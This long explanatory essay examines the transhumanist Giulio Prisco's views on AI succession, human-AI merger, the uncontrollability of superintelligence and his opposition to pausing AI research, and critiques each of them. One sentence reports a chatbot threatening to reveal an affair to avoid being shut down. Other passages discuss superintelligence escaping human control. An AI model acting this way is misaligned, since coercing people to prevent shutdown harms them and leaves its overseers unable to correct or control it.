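# Giulio Prisco on superintelligence and the merger of humans with AI

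## Who is Giulio Prisco, and what does he say about superintelligence?

Giulio Prisco is an Italian writer, a physicist by training and a longtime figure in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits, including death, through technology. He writes about spaceflight, physics, religion and artificial intelligence. He expects machines far more intelligent than people to replace biological humans as the leading form of intelligent life. He hopes that human minds will join them, and he opposes every proposal to stop developing such machines.

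### Career and publications

Prisco was born in Naples in 1957 and studied physics and computer science, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, a profile from 2019. He began his career at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and then moved to the European Space Agency. Accounts of his rank at the agency differ. Danaylov (2012), in *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church*, introduces him as a former senior manager there, while Mindplex (2024), the online magazine that hired him as senior editor that October, describes him as a space systems analyst at the agency and later a senior manager in the public space sector. He later worked as a consultant, mostly on virtual reality, and then as a journalist.

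Prisco did his transhumanist work alongside his paid career. In 2002 he joined the board of the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), the movement's main international body. He also served as its executive director. He is president of the Italian Transhumanist Association.

In 2008 he helped launch the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which billed itself as the world's first "UNreligion" and held its first large meeting inside the online game World of Warcraft. Its members planned to take nothing on faith, to find out whether the universe contained transcendence, and to try to build it if it did not. Two years later the Turing Church replaced the Order. Its name plays on the Church–Turing thesis, the principle in computer science that a simple idealized machine can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. The Turing Church has consisted of online talks, a website, a Facebook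 group (860 members in August 2019) and, more recently, a newsletter and podcast. It has no building, worship or fixed creed.

Cosmism unites these ideas. It is the view, first developed in Russia, that humanity's task is to spread through the universe and overcome death. Its best-known founders were the librarian Nikolai Fedorov, who proposed that science should one day bring the dead back to life, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the father of the Soviet space program. Prisco considers himself a modern cosmist, along with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In 2009, well over a decade before ChatGPT, the two worked on a list of predictions called *Ten Cosmist Convictions*. The first was that humans would merge with technology "to a rapidly increasing extent", followed by predictions of sentient AI and mind uploading.

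Prisco has written three books. *Tales of the Turing Church* (2020, though the World Religions and Spirituality Project gives 2018) looks for a religion that people who accept modern science could also accept. *Futurist Spaceflight Meditations* (2021) calls the first steps off the Earth the most important task of the present. *Irrational Mechanics* (2024) imagines a future science that would permit faster-than-light travel, time travel and the resurrection of the dead. Prisco presents the book as a narrative sketch and does not claim to have the theory.

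Prisco's plainest statements about superintelligence are in shorter pieces: newsletters, book reviews for Mindplex, recorded talks, and articles in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. The journal belongs to Terasem, an organization that the biopharmaceutical executive Martine Rothblatt created and that is interested in preserving personalities as digital records. Prisco and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion, announced the journal's relaunch in December 2024 in *Terasem’s new Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Bainbridge and Prisco, 2024). The journal is small, and its July 2026 issue, *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, Vol. 14, Iss. 1* (Terasem, 2026), has six pieces. Prisco wrote two, both of which had already run on Mindplex, and Bainbridge wrote two more. Prisco also edited a summary of an online colloquium, most of which was drafted by Anthropic's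 model Claude.

This is opinion writing, much of it published in places where Prisco is also an editor. He argues from analogy, from books he admires and from conviction. He runs no experiments on AI systems and offers no formal model of how a superintelligence would behave. The lack of data is no reason to dismiss his arguments, but it means they depend on their reasoning.

Scholars of religion took an interest in Prisco early. Robert Geraci, who holds a chair in religion and culture at Knox College, reported in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Prisco expected transhumanist promises of immortality and resurrection to compete soon with the established religions, without the bigotry and violence he associated with them. Bainbridge, who described the launch of the Order of Cosmic Engineers in a 2017 book on secularization, now shares editorials with Prisco. Prisco has also reviewed Geraci's latest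 book and argued with him about it.

### The vocabulary, and Moravec's "mind children"

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a machine that can match people in every field. The singularity is the point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. The usual reasoning is that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, at a pace nobody could follow. Mind uploading is copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Nobody can do this, and people have long disagreed about whether the result would be the same person. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend or value.

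The phrase "mind children" comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who published *Mind Children* in 1988. Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain at roughly ten trillion operations a second by scaling up from the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought engineers understood best. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

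Human beings pass on two inheritances, one through genes and one through culture, and Moravec thought the cultural one had long since become the faster and more important. So far it has needed human bodies and brains to carry it, but it no longer will once machines can maintain and improve themselves. Such machines would share no genes with people, but they would inherit what people know and have made, and Moravec thought that was enough to make them humanity's children. He expected them to work for their parents for a while and then leave to seek their fortunes in the wider universe, while the parents faded away.

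Moravec also saw a way for humans to join their mind children. He described a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, until the person is running on a machine. Prisco wants both this future and the book's other one, in which the mind children succeed humans. The phrase "mind children" has also spread beyond transhumanist circles. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

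### Four claims

Prisco tends to present his position as a single vision. It is easier to judge as four claims:

- AIs will succeed biological humans as the leading form of intelligent life.
- Humans will merge with these successors, until nobody can tell the human part from the artificial part.
- Nobody will control a superintelligence, whether by alignment or by any other means.
- AI research should not be stopped or paused.

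Prisco forecasts succession, merger and the failure of control. He also advises against a pause, and whether that advice is right depends on what is worth wanting as well as on what will happen.

People who accept one of these claims often reject another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, agree with Prisco that nobody could control one built with present techniques, but they conclude that governments must ban it. James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, wrote in *Novacene* (2019) that digital beings would replace humanity, and he was at peace with that. Prisco adopts this idea from Lovelock but describes himself as more optimistic, because he thinks the digital beings will take people with them. A reader with no interest in cosmic destiny might still oppose a pause because China would ignore it, which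 is one of Prisco's reasons.

If humans merge with AI, humanity continues through the succession instead of being replaced. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, nobody can force it to bring human minds along, so the hopeful version of Prisco's future depends on the machines being willing to do so.

### What he said, and when

In the late 1990s, Prisco was on the Extropians mailing list, the main meeting place for transhumanists that decade. The evidence for his views at the time is his own recollection. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, a 2026 podcast with the philosopher who led the Extropian movement, he says he loved the period's optimism but found its timelines unrealistic.

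Some of that caution remained in August 2012, when Danaylov interviewed Prisco for a podcast about the singularity. They discussed why Prisco was "a singularitarian who doesn't believe in the singularity". Danaylov's favorite line from the conversation, "The end is not the end", was about death. The great promise was resurrection by future science, and Danaylov's list of topics doesn't mention controlling or banning AI.

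In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Prisco refused to sign, and within weeks he explained why in Turing Church's *Let our mind children grow into their cosmic destiny*. His practical objection was that militaries, corporations and criminals would carry on in secret. His deeper objection was that present AIs are "our mind children in embryo". He acknowledged that this might sound odd, since he himself called them mindless chatbots, but his views had changed. He had always thought digital computers could be conscious, but he used to believe that consciousness with free will needed a biological brain or some exotic future machine. Now he was "more open" to finding it in ordinary computers. He guessed that biological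 humans would be gone in a few million years, but he was "persuaded" that humans and machines would become one and the same thing.

Prisco makes all four claims in a question-and-answer text of mid-2024, which he compiled from an interview and a talk in Italian and published in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, Vol. 12, Iss. 1*. The text was prompted by effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Prisco supports it but would like a version "with a human face". He is blunter about control here than anywhere else. He argues that parents cannot control children who are only a little quicker than they are, so the idea of controlling minds millions of times quicker is ridiculous, and "if anything, they will control us." He limits this claim to the long term, and expects that in the near future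 society will absorb AI in a way that is good overall. He also calls proposals to stop development ridiculous, and dangerous because they would leave the technology to China and to terrorist groups. He expects humans and AI to merge into a single posthuman species that will conquer the universe.

On September 23, 2025, Mindplex published Prisco's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*. Despite its confident title, Prisco grants that the alignment problem cannot be solved and that the extinction the book describes is possible, though he finds it implausible. He rejects the book's proposed global moratorium as both unenforceable and wrong. He now calls the successors "grandchildren", and the merger plays almost no part in the review, though it was prominent a year earlier.

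At the two Terasem colloquia of 2025, Prisco also argued that future AIs will be persons, though he told the December meeting that he did not mean today's language models. On the *Turing Church podcast* for February 2026, the biotechnology writer Gregory Stock doubted that intelligence will spread far into space. Prisco replied that AIs could travel slowly to another star and build receivers there, after which "human uploads or AI colonists" could follow at the speed of light. In May, by Prisco's summary of the talk, he told the designer and transhumanist Natasha Vita-More that AI was a "framework technology" that might finally advance other Extropian hopes, including nanotechnology and life extension. Prisco had earlier found the old timelines too optimistic, but he now described himself as far more optimistic about rapid progress.

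The July 2026 issue of the Terasem journal contains Prisco's two most recent substantial statements. One is his review of Geraci's *Futureproofing Humanity*, in which he defends the technology billionaires whom Geraci criticizes and says he spends no time worrying about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The other begins as a survey of space news, including NASA's plans for a Moon base and SpaceX's plans for data centers in orbit, and ends with the idea that machines will succeed humans. "We may be witnessing the construction of our successor species," Prisco writes. He anticipates a civilization across the solar system in which machines live alongside humans and count as persons. He thinks the machine part of humanity will have to take over for the journey to the stars, unless physicists find a way to travel faster than light.

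Prisco's wording about the human share in that journey has softened. In 2023 he was persuaded that people and machines would become one. In 2024 he said that our mind children "will take us with them". In 2026 he told Terasem's readers that "we can only make peace" with the machines' takeover and hope that some form of mind uploading will let human consciousness take part. His confidence that machines will succeed humans has not weakened. The day after the issue came out, he was due to host another colloquium, with the announced theme of a better "Spaceflight Revolution" and Geraci among the speakers.

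## Why does he welcome AIs as humanity's successors?

Prisco welcomes AI successors because he thinks they can do something that matters more than keeping the human body going. Set out as steps, his argument is short:

1. Intelligence ought to spread through the universe.
2. Biological humans are poorly suited to deep space.
3. Intelligent machines are well suited to it.
4. Humanity's part in the task is therefore to give rise to those machines.

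The two middle steps are the easiest to defend. In the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026), Prisco describes humans as fragile and dependent on water, life support and heavy shielding. A machine needs no oxygen, and he thinks cosmic radiation would be background noise to it. He overstates this, since radiation also damages electronics and engineers must harden chips for use in space. In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025), he adds that robots don't sleep or get lonely, and that a backup would preserve what a lost robot knew. Some scientists outside transhumanism expect much the same. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists (Part 2)?* (2025) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks future technological evolution could surpass humans by as much as humans surpass slime mold.

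Prisco's opening step needs more support than he gives it. He calls the spread of intelligence our "cosmic destiny and duty", but a reader could accept that intelligence will spread and still deny that people have a duty to spread it. His wording also assumes part of the conclusion. Prisco (2024), in *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 13*, stipulates that "we" always includes AI mind children, uploaded minds and human–AI hybrids, so his claim that we will go to the stars could be true even if no human body ever left the solar system. He talks this way because he follows the novelist Stanisław Lem in drawing no sharp line between natural and artificial processes, and so sees AI as the next stage of evolution. But even if AI is natural, it doesn't follow that people have a duty to help it spread, since pandemics are natural too and people have no duty to spread them.

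Someone who wants life to fill the universe could also choose life other than AI. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) quotes the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, who would rather see the entire biosphere extend beyond Earth. This expansion would start with closed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars or water-rich asteroids and spread as organisms adapted. Prisco would probably object that this is too slow. He said in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024) that the universe wants intelligent life to expand "much faster than biological life can".

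### What he takes from Lovelock

Prisco found a model for accepting the succession in *Novacene*, which Lovelock published when he was almost 100. In Prisco's summary, the new digital beings cooperate with humans for as long as they need them. Then they take charge of their own evolution, accelerate it and leave humans behind. Lovelock told his readers not to be depressed by this: "We have played our part."

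In his 2023 Turing Church newsletter, Prisco wrote that having played our part "is good enough for me". He turned to the merger only afterward, as the reason he is more optimistic than Lovelock. So his welcome for the machines is meant to hold even if no humans join them. But he doesn't sound entirely at ease with that outcome. In the first of the 2025 Mindplex articles, he declares that the universe belongs to the mind children, then introduces the merger "on a less gloomy note".

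### Thermodynamics and the "will of the universe"

Prisco bases his claim that the universe wants something, and wants it fast, partly on physics that he shares with effective accelerationism (e/acc). Two pseudonymous X users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, started that movement. Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computers before founding the AI hardware company Extropic. Prisco sees e/acc as the Extropian movement adapted to this decade and traces both to the Italian futurists of the early twentieth century. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, probably the best-known e/acc text, quotes the futurists' own manifesto.

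The physics starts from the second law of thermodynamics. A system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings moves toward maximum disorder, which physicists measure as entropy. Gas in one corner of a box spreads until it fills the box, after which nothing important happens. Living things avoid this by taking in usable energy, using it and discharging the waste. An organism can lower its own entropy only by raising that of its surroundings by at least as much.

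The physicist Jeremy England has a theory of how such pockets of order arise. Prisco counts it among several emerging theories in which local order is necessary to global disorder, because the universe runs down fastest by producing ordered things that use up energy. His favorite illustration is a room that would get untidy slowly if left to itself, so the universe "creates a messy teenager and puts him in the room". In *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 12*, Prisco (2024) cites England on parallels between the theory and AI, and suggests that language models may manifest "the same universal forces that produced you and me".

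Prisco says that to align with the universe's "thermodynamic will", people must create extremely ordered systems and make them grow. He says full-speed AI development is right because it reflects what we might call the will of the universe.

Even as physics, this goes beyond the second law, which determines the direction of change but not its speed. Ordered systems also don't always create disorder fastest. A fire, for example, would wreck the room faster than the teenager would. England's theory might explain how matter organizes itself when energy flows through it, but it wouldn't establish how much organized matter we should make.

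Even if physics did favor the machines, it would not follow that people should too, as Prisco's own example shows. He notes that a living organism reaches equilibrium with the rest of the world only when it dies. In that sense physics favors death, which Prisco has spent decades hoping science will undo. He must therefore have some other standard for deciding which physical tendencies deserve help, and once he has it, the thermodynamics adds nothing to his case.

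He could reply that he means "will" more literally than a physicist would. In his draft on cosmic engineering, Prisco describes a "cosmic operating system", also known as Mind at Large or God, which has goals and can pursue them through mindless processes or through civilizations. If such a mind exists, the universe can want things. But then the argument rests on a religious belief that England's theory doesn't support, and people would still have to decide whether to do what the universe wants.

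Prisco disagrees with e/acc about Nick Land, the English philosopher who partly inspired it. Land sees the self-accelerating "techno-capitalist machine" as the main engine of history. Prisco describes that engine as one of metal and fire, indifferent to people's hopes and sufferings. He answers that humans are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will and the universe cannot be completely indifferent to them, which is why he asks for a "human face".

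The amendment is humane, but it undercuts the original argument. People who want AI research stopped are also part of the universe. If their wishes count toward the universe's will too, then appealing to that will can't settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

It's also a mild amendment. Prisco wants the human face only "as far as possible", because cosmic destiny and duty come first. He names no human interest for which he would slow down. When the interviewer raised inequality, he replied that consumer technologies such as cell phones increase it at first but reduce it in the end. He concedes that e/acc can seem "too cold and metallic", but complains that politically correct bureaucrats and enemies of progress make this criticism far too often.

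### Why he expects AIs to be persons

Prisco cares about the difference between a civilization of minds and an unconscious factory, even though the factory would increase entropy just as well. In the second Mindplex article, he writes that whether the succession should make people happy depends on whether they see the mind children "as cold machines or as people".

Prisco thinks a person has both consciousness and free will. He uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness, which says that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Nagel's example was a bat, whose experience of the world through sonar must be very unlike a human's. Prisco expects machine consciousness to also be alien at first, and to become more human as AIs get robot bodies and deal with people in real time.

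Prisco's evidence for AI personhood is mostly behavior. He thinks that soon after a machine passes the Turing test, meaning that people can't reliably tell its conversation from a human's, it will be difficult to deny that AIs are persons. Because the test measures only conversation, he also points to a similarity in how people and language models learn. He supposes that he learned to talk by hearing which words people used in which situations, which is more or less what a language model does.

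He found the question of free will harder to settle. In his article *Bats and bits*, in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2023), he explains why he changed his mind about it twice. He defines free will as the ability to make choices that the rest of the universe doesn't entirely determine. At first he reasoned that he was a physical system with free will, so a computer, also a physical system, could have it too. Later he came to think that free will depends on quantum randomness in the brain. Engineers design digital computers to keep randomness out. A bit should flip only when the program dictates it, and the machine corrects accidental flips as errors. On this view, a computer might passively observe the world while wrongly believing that it was acting freely, and so might a human mind uploaded to one.

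He gave up that view after thinking about what he calls global determinism. In this picture, the universe computes itself "all at once", rather than the past determining the future moment by moment, and only the whole of space and time determines what happens at any point. The whole determines your actions, which also help determine it. Prisco regards this loop as a sort of free will, and computers are part of it just as people are. He adds that chance can affect computers anyway, since hardware can generate truly random numbers and language models have a temperature setting that introduces randomness into their output.

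This is a very low bar for free will. A thermostat is part of the universe too, and a roulette wheel is unpredictable, but neither makes choices. The argument therefore depends on consciousness, and Prisco concludes that if a digital computer is conscious, then it is a conscious free agent. He offers little support for that condition beyond remarking that he never had any doubt. He also has a reservation about today's hardware, since future computers based on new technologies, perhaps quantum ones, might suit human-like minds better.

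### If the successors feel nothing

The philosopher David Pearce, a fellow transhumanist, challenged that "if" at the Terasem colloquium of December 2025. According to the summary in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, he discussed the phenomenal binding problem. Even if each of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain had a tiny experience of its own, why would a person experience one unified scene instead of 86 billion separate specks? Pearce argued that no known physical mechanism would let a classical digital computer achieve this unity. He called today's AIs "digital zombies" and said that even a complete emulation of a brain on such a computer would be one. Its components might have minuscule experiences, but these would never combine into the experience of a single subject.

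In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) compares a unified mind in software to the population of China suddenly fusing into one subject of experience, and says known physics could explain neither. He conjectures that binding, which unifies a mind, is a quantum phenomenon. He acknowledges a strong objection, that quantum states in a brain fall apart too quickly. He proposes testing the idea with a form of interferometry, which measures the wave behavior of matter. When Gregory Stock and others asked how anyone could tell that an AI wasn't conscious if it passed every test, Pearce said that behavior would never be enough and that someone would have to connect the machine directly to a mind already known to be conscious.

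Pearce argues well against relying on the Turing test, since a system trained on human writing should be able to talk eloquently about consciousness whether or not it feels anything. His case that digital computers can't be conscious at all is weaker. Nobody knows how brains bind experience either, so the lack of a known mechanism in computers proves little, and confidence is hard to justify on either side. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, Cameron Berg similarly criticized a papal encyclical in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that the science of consciousness is too unsettled for a flat denial that AI could have an inner life.

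Prisco wrote in 2023 that if sentience is quantum, quantum computers could be sentient. Humanity's successors might then only need different hardware to be sentient. This only partly solves the problem, because today's AIs run on classical chips, and Prisco rules out both controlling AI and pausing its development. He therefore has no way to make sure that sentient AIs reach the stars first.

If unconscious AIs succeed us, most of what he hopes for is lost. They could settle the galaxy and solve problems no human could understand, but none of it would mean anything to anyone. Human uploads running on the same hardware would be unconscious too. Pearce pointed out that an AI that can't feel can neither suffer nor care, and that it could transform the cosmos without any insight into whether it was causing joy or misery. Only the thermodynamic argument would still hold, which is a good reason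 not to rely on it.

Prisco's advice would make such a mistake harder to notice. In Mindplex's *The elephant at Starbase* (2025), he tells space enthusiasts that they can make peace with AI going to the stars in their place only by learning to see AIs as persons, but wanting peace of mind is not evidence that AIs are conscious. He had already written that he was training his emotions to find hope in the prospect of AI going instead.

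### "Why not send just Hal?"

Several guests at a colloquium Prisco hosted on July 20, 2025 objected to leaving space to machines, even if the machines turn out to be persons. The invitation, Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium next Sunday, July 20. You are invited!* (2025), asked, "Why not send just Hal?", referring to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that could have run its spaceship without the astronauts.

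Prisco counted only the physicist Frank Tipler as definitely in favor of leaving space to AI. Tipler predicted that AIs would eventually have to annihilate the Earth's matter, humans included, and would later resurrect everyone as simulations. Stefano Vaj, secretary of the Italian Transhumanist Association, admitted an emotional bias toward human space travel but argued that anyone who accepts AIs as humanity's successors on Earth should also accept them as successors in space. The other four speakers wanted biological humans to keep an essential role.

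The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared space exploration to lifting weights, according to the summary in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025). Someone who only wants to move heavy objects should use a forklift, but a forklift doesn't help someone who wants to get stronger. Mizrahi thinks space gives people a chance to develop courage and perseverance, and that full automation would take that chance away. He also warned of "agency laundering", in which companies blame an AI for harm they caused, such as debris in orbit. The forklift comparison is the strongest objection to Prisco's argument. The efficiency of robots is a reason to prefer them only if the goal is to get intelligence to the stars by any means. Humans don't become braver by watching robots, even if the robots are persons with courage of their own.

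Michelle Hanlon, a space lawyer, argued that people carry their culture with them, as the Polynesian navigators did, and that only human settlers can challenge a body of space law built around states. She also called AI predictable and contrasted it with astronauts who took communion or played golf on the Moon. Her claim about predictability is weak, because Mizrahi had just described a chatbot that threatened to reveal an affair to avoid a shutdown.

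Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society, rejected the idea of AIs as humanity's successors. He believes the purpose of settling space is to expand human freedom, and that AI is a tool like fire or the steam engine. A Martian colony of perhaps 50,000 people would be so short of labor that each settler would need AI to do the work of many specialists. When asked what would happen if a superintelligence refused to be a tool, Zubrin said in Turing Church's *Next Terasem Colloquium on December 14* (2025) that this was possible, but that the current threat came from tyrants using AI for surveillance. His plan could work for Mars in the near future, but it does not address the machines Prisco has in mind.

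Prisco gave his own answer in the paper *Bats or bits to the stars?*, published in July 2025, though he calls it "tentative" in Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium, July 20, 2025* (2025). He had worked through the same question in the two Mindplex articles in February. There he first considers the most efficient option, which is to save the money spent on crewed programs, build conscious robots and send them. He then backs away from it for two reasons. His forecasts about AI might be wrong, in which case waiting for better machines would waste time needed for space expansion. And crewed missions inspire young people to become scientists and engineers, who would then speed up other technologies, including AI.

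Mizrahi would find neither reason satisfying, since both treat human explorers as a means to something else. After readers' replies ranged from an enthusiastic yes to an emphatic no, Prisco gave human settlers a larger role. He wrote that younger enthusiasts legitimately hope to go themselves, and that most people will keep using "human" to mean biological human until about the end of the century. He wants biological humans to settle the solar system in that time, with AI's help, before the mind children leave for the stars.

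In a mailing-list exchange in *The elephant in the space mission control room*, Prisco (2025) predicts that after the merger the AI part will keep growing until very little remains that we would call human. He thinks it's important to learn to see the result as "the fully human persons of the future", so he may no longer be using the word "human" as most people do.

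## How does he expect humans to merge with AI?

Prisco describes three ways for people to join their mind children, sometimes on the same page:

- People put AI into themselves through brain implants.
- AIs take in parts of uploaded people, which he calls "mind grafts".
- People live on only through their successors, as ancestors do through descendants.

Implants are the clearest case of a merger, because the same person exists before and after the operation. A mind graft joins something human to an AI, but the person who supplied the human part gets no obvious benefit and will still grow old and die. Living on through descendants is replacement, because nobody's own mind continues.

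Prisco tends to blur that last distinction. In the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2023), he tells readers that their ancestors live in them "in a very meaningful sense", and that they will similarly live in a future society of cosmic engineers. He then adds that "perhaps, just perhaps" the mind children will bring a new version of the reader back to life, which would be unnecessary if living on through descendants were really survival.

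Implants may be only a stage. When Gregory Stock described a cyborg future in March 2026, Prisco answered that the organic part would eventually disappear and people would become part of future computational structures. This could still be a merger if it happened gradually, as with Moravec's robot surgeon, because there would never be a second copy of the person. But it would require devices that can replace neurons, and today's implants mostly just record neurons' activity.

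Some of Prisco's friends mean much less by merging. Natasha Vita-More told him in May that she wants to keep her body and upgrade it. According to the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2026), she used "human-AI merge" at the December 2025 Terasem colloquium to mean a practical approach to living with AI, which includes learning to prompt it well and check its output.

### What he takes from Kurzweil

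The inventor Ray Kurzweil is Prisco's main authority on the merger. In 2023, Prisco cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on the subject. In 2024, just after the book's sequel came out, he wrote that he totally agreed with Kurzweil.

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that around 2045, with help from superhuman AI, engineers will connect brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. He expects these to vastly expand the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and reasoning. He also suggests that people may one day be able to transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium.

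In Kurzweil's main scenario, a living person's mind expands into the machine. In Prisco's 2024 proposal, data from a person becomes part of an AI, which need not stay connected to that person. Prisco totally agrees with Kurzweil, but the two ideas differ enough that someone could find either one believable and reject the other.

### The "inner LLM"

Prisco outlines his proposal in a few sentences of the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024). It works like this:

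1. A brain implant, such as the one Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing, records large volumes of data from a person's mind.
2. Engineers use the data to build a model of the person's internal mental language. Prisco calls it an "inner LLM", after the large language models behind chatbots.
3. The model becomes a module or subsystem of an AI.

He expects future minds to be hybrids of this sort, with natural and artificial parts that would be impossible and pointless to separate. He doesn't say which signals the implant would record or how much data would be enough.

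In *The Cosmic Visions of the Turing Church*, Prisco discusses a simpler, related idea called "soft uploading", which needs no surgery and relies on extensive records of a person's life. He told Max More in May 2026 that a superintelligent AI might one day reconstruct someone from such records. He has a personal interest in this, since he says he can't afford cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at low temperature in the hope of later revival.

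A life might supply about 274 million words of speech, assuming 15,000 words a day for 50 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 40,000 times as much.

A lifetime of talk is therefore far too little to train a large language model from scratch. Engineers could instead take a model already trained on other people's writing and adjust it to the individual. This is practical, but most of the knowledge in the resulting "inner" model would come from strangers.

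The record would also leave out whatever the person never said, including private thoughts, mental images, physical skills and how a mood feels. Prisco acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, when he wrote that people are "first and foremost embodied animals" and that language models don't reflect their non-verbal behavior. He expected robot bodies to fix this for AIs, but a robot body wouldn't restore a particular person's way of moving. A microphone could record the spoken words, so the implant is worth having only if it captures the rest.

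### What brain implants can record

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. In January 2026, the company reported 21 trial participants, who have severe paralysis and use the device mainly to control computers by thinking about movement. Some have also moved a robotic arm. Paradromics has built a device with 421 electrodes for restoring speech, and Synchron threads 16 electrodes through a blood vessel to avoid open brain surgery.

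The best evidence for Prisco's idea comes from academic research on speech. For *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz and colleagues worked with four people who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When participants silently imagined saying sentences, a computer decoded the words from a vocabulary of 125,000 with up to 74% accuracy. The team could also detect some of the numbers participants thought of as they counted shapes on a screen.

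An implant can pick up at least some inner speech, but the decoder recovered words, mostly ones that people were deliberately imagining. A model of a personality would need the memories and motives that lead someone to choose those words, and the decoder didn't recover them.

Implants will improve, but the target Neuralink gave in 2025, more than 25,000 channels by 2028, would still mean only one channel for every 3.4 million neurons. Whole brain emulation, the more thorough form of uploading, would require much more. *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, puts the number of connections in the human brain at more than 100 trillion.

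In May, Prisco mentioned a possible first step toward uploading, in which researchers linked a fruit fly's connectome, the wiring diagram of its brain, to a simulated body. Researchers mapped the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons by slicing up a dead fly's brain. The "inner LLM" would avoid the need for such mapping by modeling what a mind produces instead of how its neurons connect.

### Building copies from interviews

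Researchers have already built language-model copies of individuals without any implants. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one transcript at a time and told it to answer questions as the interviewee would.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the copies gave the same answers as the people they copied about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the copies did 85% as well as the people themselves. The copies did less well at predicting behavior in economic games, which involve decisions about money.

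This is impressive given that the average transcript had only about 6,500 words, fewer than a person speaks in half a day at the rate assumed above.

A larger test was less encouraging. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, used detailed survey data to build digital copies of Americans and compared the copies with the people across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a copy's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, where 1 means the copies track the differences between people perfectly and 0 means they don't track them at all. The copies also varied less than real people do. Richer personal data helped predict how people differed from each other but did little to help predict anyone's exact answers.

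The two results are compatible. Many people answer survey questions alike, so a model can often be right by predicting what a typical person would say. Correlation is a harder test because it measures whether the model captures what sets one person apart. Those individual differences are what matter for a mind graft, since an AI trained on the internet already reflects what typical people are like.

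Better records and better models should raise these scores. But even a perfect score would show only that the copy can predict the person. Someone married for 50 years might guess nearly all of their spouse's answers, but the two are still different people.

### Two copies of one person

In the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), Prisco proposes sending a crew of AIs and uploaded humans into space on a starship as small as a Coke can. Lasers would push it to nearly the speed of light. He would send two or three ships, each carrying a copy of the same crew, in case one is lost.

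Suppose each ship carries an identical copy of a living woman, Anna, who stays on Earth. Both copies would answer any question exactly as she would. Then one ship hits a dust grain and is destroyed, while Anna is still at home and the other copy is still on its way. The two copies had equally good claims to be Anna, but they were different individuals, each with its own experiences from launch onward. They can't both have been the same person as her, and their accuracy couldn't settle which one was. So although the spare ship protects the mission, it doesn't help Anna herself survive.

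Stefano Vaj raised this problem at Prisco's July 2025 colloquium. He compared uploading to a teleporter that destroys a traveler in one place and builds an identical copy in another. He argued that anyone who accepts this as travel should accept uploading too. But he noted that if the original survives, there are two selves, which then diverge. He cited a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan in which ethical rules require destroying the original after the scan. That would keep the two from meeting, but it's hard to see how killing the original could make the copy the same person.

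Prisco's best defense probably comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person isn't what matters in survival. If someone's memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, that could be about as good as ordinary survival, even if they continue in two places. On this view Anna has reason to be glad about both ships. But the copies would have to really have her memories and intentions, and a model that only learned to give her answers might not have them.

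The philosopher Huaping Wang (2026) rejects the whole project, arguing that uploading is pointless if the upload isn't conscious, and that if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to the upload and no longer to the original person. The first claim is persuasive for anyone who wants to go on having experiences. The second relies on his view that a mind can't be separated from the physical conditions that produce it, which supporters of uploading deny.

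Stock leaves the question open, though he is working with Hanson Robotics on an avatar of himself. He thinks good imitations will comfort the bereaved. He may be right, but they would not help the people who died.

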